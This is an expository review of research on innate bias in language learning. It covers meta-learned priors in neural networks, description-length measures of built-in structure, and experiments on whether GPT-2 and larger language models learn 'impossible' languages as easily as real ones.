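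But the parsers receive a good deal of help. Lappin and Shieber defend Collins's use of correct trees partly by citing a study in which parents rephrased between half and two thirds of the mistakes made by children aged two to two and a half. The comparison is poor because a parent who rephrases a sentence gives the child a better sentence, not a diagram of its phrases. Klein and Manning's results are therefore more relevant to children, but they come from sentences of at most ten words. On English sentences that short, a program that learns nothing and always groups each word with everything after it scores about 60%. The parsers learned something about English phrases, but less than one might infer from a score of 77.6%.

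### A prior put in by training

Choosing an architecture is a clumsy way to give a network a particular bias, as the unexpected difference between LSTMs and GRUs shows. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to put a chosen bias into the starting weights instead. They began with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before the learner has any data. Their hypotheses were invented languages, defined by combining simple operations such as joining two strings, choosing between them, or repeating a string any number of times. Another operation, synchrony, makes separate parts of a string match. The prior gives higher probability to languages that need fewer operations.

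Meta-learning, or learning to learn, was used to transfer this prior to a network. In each round, the training program picks a language at random according to the prior and produces two sets of strings from it. It makes a temporary copy of the network, trains the copy on the first set in the ordinary way, and measures the copy's error on the second set. It then discards the copy and adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have reduced that error. After 25,000 rounds with different languages, the network's weights are a good starting point for learning many languages and are not specialized for any one of them.

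McCoy and Griffiths compared two LSTMs that were identical except for their starting weights, which were specially prepared in one and random in the other. They tested both on 56 of the invented languages that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used for their program-searching learner. The network with random weights needed about ten times as many examples as that learner to reach the same score, while the prepared network needed about the same number. The prepared network took at most five minutes to learn a language, compared with up to seven days for the program-searching learner.

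Yang and Piantadosi's learner would be too slow to learn from a large body of English, but McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on 8.6 million words of speech to children. They measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. The special starting weights reduced this only from 19.75 to 19.66, but they made more difference when there was less English to learn from. In the paper's 2023 preprint, the weights reduced the perplexity of a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text from 57.4 to 51.2.

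The clearest benefit for grammar was in sentences with repeated structures. The prepared network was usually better at recognising that "is blue" can complete "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" but not "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen". On one of the two test sets that included such sentences, the network had no advantage when the researchers left those sentences out.

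The researchers then changed the prior and kept everything else the same. When they left out repetition, the network became much worse at learning invented languages that required it. When they left out synchrony, it became worse at languages that required both synchrony and repetition. Networks with the same architecture and learning rule can therefore have different built-in structure, because the starting weights are part of that structure.

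The effects on English were harder to predict. Removing repetition made the network worse on average at sentences like the one about the book, as expected, but so did removing synchrony. The researchers had also expected synchrony to strengthen a network's tendency to predict a repeated sentence, but this tendency was about equally strong in all the prepared networks, whether or not the prior included synchrony.

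### Did the network acquire the prior?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network had acquired something more specific than a preference for simplicity. They invented 5,000 languages of varying complexity and trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the networks had absorbed the prior, those trained on complex languages should have generalised badly, but there was no significant difference between the two groups.

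Preparation on a single language could help as much as preparation on all 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism. One such language consists of "abc", "aabbcc" and so on, in which a learner has to keep count. Simpler languages, such as strings of any number of a's, gave little benefit. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs had learned to count, or something similar, and could use this ability in other languages. GRUs, which cannot learn to count in this way, gained nothing from the same preparation. The researchers did not look for a counter inside the networks, but the difference between the architectures is strong indirect evidence for one.

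*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that starting weights are not a prior. A prior continues to count against unlikely hypotheses however long the learner studies the data. Starting weights affect where learning begins, but nothing afterwards keeps the network near them. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the data, depending on the number of examples. When Well and colleagues trained for about 50 passes, the networks increasingly memorised their examples and became worse at predicting new strings.

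They also tested whether the network had learned the language "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. McCoy and Griffiths had scored it only on the 25 most common strings, many of which occur in training. With 1,000 training strings, the network stopped at the right point for strings with up to 38 a's, but began to stop too early on longer ones. With 100,000, it was correct only up to 45 a's. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had found the exact rule, which works for any number of a's.

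These criticisms refute the claim that the network learns in the same way as Yang and Piantadosi's model. They matter less for the study of children, who do not have to match 46 a's with 46 b's. The main result also still holds, since changing only the starting weights let a network learn from far fewer examples. But the benefit depended on stopping training early, so part of the built-in structure was in the training schedule. The levels in *Rethinking innateness* are useful for describing a learner, but they do not contribute separately to what it learns.

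Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) describe what such starting weights contain in more detail in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*. They prepared transformers to learn alternating sequences such as "5 42 5 42", then trained separate copies on particular pairs of numbers. They added the weights of the copy for 1 and 5 to those of the copy for 2 and 6, then subtracted those of the copy for 2 and 5. The resulting network produced sequences of 1 and 6, which nobody had trained it to do. This worked much more reliably than with networks that had random starting weights or ordinary pre-training. Because of the preparation, learning a new first number apparently changed the weights in much the same way whatever the second number was.

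This also complicates the book's claim that only structure at the level of representations counts as innate knowledge. Starting weights belong to that level, yet the prepared transformer's weights encode no particular sequence before training and only make such sequences faster to learn. A child could similarly have detailed innate connections that make grammar easy to learn but contain no rule of grammar.

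The same ambiguity affects what McCoy and Griffiths's network would mean for nativism. According to *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another critical comment on their work, rapid learning of English would suggest that language models can be models of children "when endowed with something akin to a Universal Grammar". The comment denies that the simulations show such rapid learning, and the tiny improvement on the full body of English supports this view. In any case, repetition and matching are also useful for music and for planning actions, so a prior built from them need not be specific to language. McCoy and Griffiths suggest a better use for the method in their preprint. Researchers could give networks the different biases that nativists and empiricists propose, train them on what children hear, and see which learn most like children.

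### Why counting parameters misleads

To compare such proposals, researchers also need to know how much structure each one builds in. Counting the adjustable parameters seems an obvious way to do this, but Lappin and Shieber show why it fails. Suppose that a universal grammar has 200 switches, each on or off. A learner then has 2²⁰⁰ possible grammars to choose from. Another theory has 2²⁰ switches, or about a million, but in any human language exactly ten of them differ from their default settings. The number of possible grammars is the number of ways to choose those ten:

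(2²⁰)¹⁰ / 10! ≈ 2¹⁷⁸.

The theory with a million switches leaves the learner with about four million times fewer grammars than the theory with 200 switches. For a simple learner that picks the grammar with the fewest errors, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of grammars, so the learner should need about a tenth fewer examples under the million-switch theory.

Parameters that can take any numerical value give infinitely many hypotheses, so learning theorists use the VC dimension instead of counting hypotheses. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can fit however they are labelled. Lappin and Shieber describe a family of rules that divide a map into quarters around a central point, answering "yes" in the north-east and south-west and "no" elsewhere. Moving the central point can fit any labels on two suitably placed towns, but not on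 any three, so the dimension is 2. Some families with a single adjustable number have an infinite dimension, so the same simple method cannot learn them. For some neural networks, the number of examples needed depends on the size of the weights, not their number.

These quantities measure how much a learner still has to find out, not how much its designers had to put in. The theory with a million switches must also specify their default settings. If they are all "off", a short sentence is enough. If they follow no pattern, specifying them takes about a million bits (a bit is one yes/no choice), and the theory attributes an enormous amount of innate structure to the child.

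### Description length

A measure that includes this cost is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. The linguist John Goldsmith has proposed applying it to whole theories of language, and he develops the idea in *Empiricism and Language Learnability* (2015), a book he wrote with Nick Chater, Alexander Clark and Amy Perfors. For each theory, one adds up

L(B) + Σ [L(G) + L(D | G)],

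where B is the built-in structure, G is the grammar of one language, and D is a sample of that language. L is the length of each in bits, and the sum runs over all the languages that the theory has to cover. The last term is the length of the sample when one uses the grammar to abbreviate it, which is −log₂ of the probability that the grammar gives the sample. The theory with the smallest total is the best.

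The last term penalizes theories whose grammars are too permissive. A grammar that allows any word to follow any other is very short, but if the language has 1,000 words, each word of the sample takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to encode. A grammar that narrows the choice to 100 equally likely words reduces this to about 6.6 bits. This shortens the encoding of a 10,000-word sample by about 33,000 bits, so the narrower grammar is better unless it takes more than 33,000 extra bits to write.

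The first two terms determine when a principle is worth building in. Suppose a principle takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 50 bits in the grammar of every language. Including it makes a theory of ten languages 500 bits longer overall, but a theory of a hundred languages 4,000 bits shorter. The measure counts the assumptions of both sides. It favors nativists if their principles simplify enough grammars, and empiricists if general methods do nearly as well without those principles.

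Description length is also a sensible measure of the structure built into the network with special starting weights. A fairly short program could reproduce its millions of weights, since it would need only the list of operations, the probabilities for combining them and the training procedure. The length of that program is a better estimate of what the designers put in than the number of weights. But it doesn't show whether the structure is specific to language, since a principle that applies only to auxiliaries could be shorter than one that is useful in every domain.

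The main difficulty is that description length, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the coding language. Switching coding languages changes any description length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But the built-in structure might take only a few thousand bits to describe, and the translation program could be just as long. A nativist could shorten the description of universal grammar by choosing a coding language full of grammatical terms, and an empiricist could lengthen it by choosing one designed for arithmetic. A difference of a few hundred bits between two theories is therefore weak evidence unless it persists across several coding languages that neither side designed.

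## The opposite objection, that a learner can be too general

A learner with a short description has few built-in assumptions, and Noam Chomsky thinks that language models have too few. In 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that such models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is an invented one with rules that linguists believe no human language uses, such as placing "not" after the third word of every sentence. Chomsky argues that if a model learns such languages as easily as real ones, its success with English is no evidence about human language. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which he compares this to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", which would accommodate impossible laws of nature as well as the real ones.

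Nativists hold that an innate endowment also limits what people can learn. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine (2025) that if people are hardwired to learn certain things, they must also be "hardwired not to learn other things".

### Whether one learner can meet both demands

A critic could ask a language learner to succeed with music and proteins, and also to struggle with scrambled English. These demands are compatible, because a learner can work in many subjects and still find certain patterns hard in all of them. For example, a learner with a short memory has trouble connecting distant items, whether they are words, notes or moves in a game. It could learn something in all three areas but learn some languages much faster than others.

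Every learner has an inductive bias, so even a general one favours some grammatical rules over others. Quanta Magazine describes Chomsky as reasoning instead that language learning would have no such preferences if it worked like other learning. Prickett's *Modelling a subregular bias in phonological learning with Recurrent Neural Networks* gives an example of such a bias from speech sounds. In several experiments, people seemed to learn sound patterns more easily when they were simple by the standards of formal language theory, which ranks patterns by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. A general sequence network had the same preference, although its architecture didn't explicitly restrict it to simple patterns.

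A general bias that excludes the right patterns is harder to find. Drummers can mark every fourth beat, so people can learn rules that depend on counting. Anyone who thinks a general limit keeps counting rules out of grammar must explain why that limit matters less in music. Perhaps people working out what a sentence means have little attention left for counting its words, but that would need separate evidence.

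### Two early experiments

In 2000 Michelle Ellefson and Morten Christiansen tested subjacency, a principle that many linguists attribute to universal grammar. It accounts for restrictions like those Pearl and Sprouse modelled. For example, it rules out "What did Sara ask why everyone likes?" because, roughly, the question word has moved across too many phrase boundaries.

Christiansen and Ellefson, in *Linguistic Adaptation without Linguistic Constraints*, describe an experiment with two artificial languages, each with six types of sentence written as strings of consonants. Four types were the same in both languages. The other two were complex questions, which obeyed subjacency in the "natural" language and broke it in the "unnatural" one. Twenty people studied each language, and those who studied the natural one were better at recognising new grammatical strings. They were better even on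 the four types that both groups had studied.

An innate subjacency principle or knowledge of English might have helped these people. Ellefson and Christiansen therefore trained Elman recurrent networks, one for each person, that had neither. The networks also learned to predict the natural language significantly better.

The sentence patterns suggest why. In the natural language, a question word in the middle of a sentence is always followed by a noun, a verb and another noun. In the unnatural language, the last noun is missing if the sentence began with a question word, so the learner has to remember how the sentence began. This fits Christiansen and Ellefson's view that subjacency reflects general limits on learning sequences. But it also means the networks may have been sensitive to distance. The experiment also covers only a small part of what linguists use subjacency to explain.

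Twenty years later, Mitchell and Bowers found much less sensitivity in a larger network (*Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, 2020). They trained an LSTM on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether it predicted a singular or a plural verb. They then retrained it on three unnatural versions of the text, each of which placed a marker at a random point in the sentence and altered what came after it.

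| What happened after the marker | Correct verb form |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary English, no marker) | 79.3% |
| The rest of the sentence was reversed | 79.3% |
| One word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed | 73.2% |
| Other words replaced the remaining words, according to a fixed scrambled dictionary | 75.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the network had only a few training runs, and the standard error for the repeated word was 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. The result for reversal is more striking because the network had to connect subjects and verbs across a point where the word order changed direction, and it did this as well as it handled ordinary English.

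### GPT-2 on scrambled English

Chomsky and the other critics cited only this experiment when they claimed that language models learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on a transformer. They altered the BabyLM text in different ways, trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the same way.

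Some versions changed the order of the tokens. One shuffled every sentence at random, while others used a fixed order for each sentence length or shuffled tokens only within windows of three, five or ten. Another put all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones. Two versions reversed all or part of each sentence. For the last group, which had counting rules, the researchers removed the endings from present-tense verbs and placed a marker for singular or plural four words or four tokens later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the comparison language, the marker came straight after the verb.

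The random shuffle was hardest for GPT-2, followed by the fixed orders based on sentence length. Shuffling within larger windows was harder than within smaller ones, and ordinary English was easier than any shuffle throughout training. The reversed and counting languages were much closer in difficulty to their comparison languages. A more detailed test of the counting languages used surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to a word. The marker's surprisal was lower when it came straight after the verb than when it came four words later. But GPT-2 learned the counting rules, and it kept track of singular and plural in much the same way in all three languages.

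Kallini and colleagues treat these results as strong evidence against Chomsky's claim. Bowers and Mitchell draw the opposite conclusion in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), because GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) adds that randomly shuffled words have no structure and so are not even an impossible language.

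Both sides have a point because they are assessing different claims. Chomsky and his colleagues said that models cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, and the fixed shuffles are a counterexample even without the random shuffle. A separate question is whether the same languages are impossible for GPT-2 and for people. GPT-2 learns reversed sentences relatively easily, which suggests that the two sets of languages differ.

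### Beyond English

The same kind of test has given mixed results in other languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues tested GPT-2 on twelve languages from four families, with the same sentences translated into each. In eleven of them, GPT-2 had lower perplexity on the real language than on every shuffled or reversed version at every point they measured. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

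However, Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three, so no single perplexity score separates possible languages from impossible ones. Requiring such a score is a severe test, since perplexity may also depend on how a tokeniser divides each language.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. They conclude that GPT-2 does not systematically separate possible languages from impossible ones.

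The total combines results that differed by type of change, though. Swapping neighbouring tokens made the language harder for GPT-2 in eight of nine cases, which agrees with the twelve-language study. Reversing the whole sentence made it harder in only two of nine, as did swapping the first and third tokens. Counting which version was easier also gives small and large differences the same weight. The results are therefore better evidence that some violations don't make a language harder for GPT-2 than that none do.

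The two studies disagree most clearly about full reversal, possibly because they trained their models differently. Ziv and colleagues used a tokeniser that splits text at spaces, along with different training settings and a different amount of text. They accept that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a good measure of how easily a model learns something should not be so sensitive to them. The choices are also part of the learner's built-in structure, so what is hard for GPT-2 to learn may vary with them.

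### Predictability and distance

Some languages are less predictable than others for any learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, so shuffling them at random adds up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of uncertainty per sentence. This alone can multiply a perfect predictor's perplexity by about 2.6. GPT-2's trouble with random shuffles is therefore poor evidence about its bias.

By contrast, a fixed, reversible rearrangement gives each English sentence exactly one scrambled counterpart, which is just as probable, so a perfect predictor would have the same average perplexity on both languages. If GPT-2 does worse on the scrambled language, the difference comes from GPT-2.

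An alteration can also make a language more predictable. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues put the words of every noun phrase into a single fixed order, sometimes one that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". GPT-2's perplexity was lower on these versions than on the originals, though often not significantly, probably because real languages allow some variation, such as "a beautiful five days", which a fixed order removes. A second test checked whether models preferred the word order they had been trained on. Models trained on the two unattested orders did worse on it than models trained on real languages, a difference that perplexity alone would not have shown.

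Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's main bias is towards information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to be close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this with languages in which nearby symbols are useless for prediction. They call a language k-antilocal if

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k,

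where W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the run of n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

To build such a language, they generated k + 1 separate sequences and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each in turn. With three sequences, the two symbols before each symbol come from the other two sequences, so they don't help predict it. For the comparison language, they placed the same sequences end to end, which made it equally predictable overall.

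GPT-2 learned every language almost perfectly, for values of k from 1 to 8. But distance slowed learning in this experiment. The model took longer to learn the interleaved languages, and the delay generally grew with k. The invented languages had only six symbols, though. McInnerney and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Taiga Someya and colleagues in which less local languages also led to worse final performance.

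A model that learns by filling in gaps showed no delay, so the bias may come from predicting from left to right. People also hear language in order, so they could share this bias without GPT-2's architecture.

### Counting and phrase structure

In the counting experiment too, the counting language might have been harder for GPT-2 because of distance rather than counting. Hunter (2025) points out in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* that the marker was four words from the verb in the counting language but next to the verb in the comparison language.

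Linguists claim that languages connect distant words through phrases, never through counting. This does not limit people to learning rules about neighbouring words, since English questions move an auxiliary across a subject of any length. To test whether a model is also biased toward phrases over counting, researchers should compare two rules that both place the marker at a distance. Hunter suggests one rule that places it four words after the verb and another that places it at the end of the verb's object.

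| Four words after the verb | At the end of the object |
|---|---|
| She paint the old garden fence S | She paint the old garden fence S |
| She paint the fence before lunch S | She paint the fence S before lunch |
| She paint it with a thick S brush | She paint it S with a thick brush |

The rules agree on the first sentence and differ on the others. If GPT-2 learned the second rule more easily, it would share a preference that linguists consider central to human language. The comparison is imperfect, because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in some sentences, and the marker is often closer to the verb under the second rule. Hunter proposes the experiment but does not run it, and says that the existing results do not address the question.

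### Models that already know English

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that GPT-2's difficulties disappear in larger models. They trained models of different sizes on altered BabyLM text and compared each model's perplexity with its perplexity on the matching unaltered text. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity.

| Altered language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
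|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models depend less on grammar and more on meaning, so they can learn an impossible language as long as its sentences can still be understood. The random order is the exception, because no rule can recover the original sentence from it.

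Size is probably not the main reason for the differences. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many weights as the Llama model, but its increases are smaller in every row. On the fixed orders, the increase for Qwen models hardly changed between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Llama and Qwen had also trained on huge amounts of ordinary text before they received the altered text. The experiment therefore measured how well they adapted from ordinary English to scrambled English, which is more like an adult learning a code than a child learning a first language.

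### What counts as impossible

People can learn some of these rules too, at least as adults. Mitchell and Bowers describe a 2003 study in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese with a few invented rules. One rule put the negative word after the third word of the sentence, and another formed questions by reversing the word order of the statement. The learners mastered the invented rules as well as the real ones, though they responded more slowly. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region associated with language, correlated with learning the real rules but not the invented ones.

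An earlier study of an invented language called Epun had a different result. Neil Smith and colleagues taught it to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, and to a comparison group. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of the sentence. The comparison group eventually learned to express negation by reversing the subject and the verb, but Christopher did not. Smith and colleagues suggested that he relied on his language faculty alone, while the others could treat the negation rule as a puzzle.

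A rule can therefore count as "impossible" even if some people can learn it. Hunter accepts that people might learn a simple counting rule in an experiment by using other mental abilities, and says the important evidence is the difference in difficulty between counting rules and phrase-based rules. This standard is reasonable, but it should also apply to networks. A network that eventually learns a counting rule might still resemble people if it learns phrase-based rules much more easily.

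A language can also be unattested without being impossible. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) distinguishes impossible languages from implausible ones, which break common tendencies, such as that languages with prepositions usually put a possessor after the thing possessed. Ziv and colleagues give the absurd case of an English in which people say every sentence four times. Nobody speaks this way, but the reason is surely not that a principle of grammar forbids it.

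Ziv and colleagues reserve "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This definition is precise, but it requires researchers to know what is innate before they decide which languages to test. The most direct evidence would come from raising children with an impossible language, which *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) calls deeply unethical.

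### How children learn, and why languages vary only so far

A theory of language learning might have to explain both how children acquire the language spoken around them and why human languages use only some of the imaginable rules. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) treats these as separate tests for a theory with no strong linguistic biases.

Suppose a network learned English from the data a child gets, and learned reversed English just as well. It would still show that a learner doesn't need language-specific structure to acquire English from such data, because that argument doesn't depend on how the learner handles other languages. But the network wouldn't explain why nobody speaks reversed English, and it would be a doubtful model of how people learn.

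The two tests are connected in practice because a learner that considers more possibilities generally needs more data to choose between them. Bowers and Mitchell criticize language models both for learning impossible languages too easily and for needing far more text than children do. A bias against languages that people never speak could help with both problems, though it would not have to be specific to language.

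The range of languages may also depend on more than how each individual learns. Christiansen and Ellefson argue that languages have adapted over generations to general limits on memory and sequence learning. If so, a bias far too weak to make a rule unlearnable could still drive it out of use. Suppose two ways of forming questions start out equally common, and each generation the learners' bias multiplies the odds in favour of one by 1.05. After 100 generations, the odds are 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 to 1, and the other form has almost disappeared. Ziv and colleagues accept that small differences in learning might grow in this way, and suggest including them in models of cultural change.

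Word order provides some evidence for this account. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, as in "eat curry" and "with a fork", while Hindi reverses both. Most languages are similarly consistent. In 1997 Christiansen and Joseph Devlin trained recurrent networks on 32 invented grammars and found that the networks learned less well when the order was less consistent. Mixed orders can place one phrase inside another, so the learner has to remember the unfinished outer phrase. Patterns that the networks learned less well also tended to be rarer in a database of 625 languages.

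This supports a general explanation of a common tendency, but inconsistent languages exist, whereas linguists know of no language with counting rules like those in the experiments. Hunter also rejects the idea that a counting language would arise and then die out. On the usual nativist view, no child's development would produce such a language. If a child somehow grew up hearing one, nativists would expect the child not to acquire its counting rules in the normal way, while a weak general bias might only slow the child down.

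Ordinary transformers are a poor test of the memory-based account because they lack some of the limits it relies on. Christiansen and Ellefson suggest that no language forms questions by reversing statements because speakers would have to hold the whole sentence in memory. A transformer can directly access every earlier word in its input, so memory is much less of an obstacle to learning such a rule. A better test would give networks a memory more like a person's and compare counting rules with phrase-based rules at equal distances.
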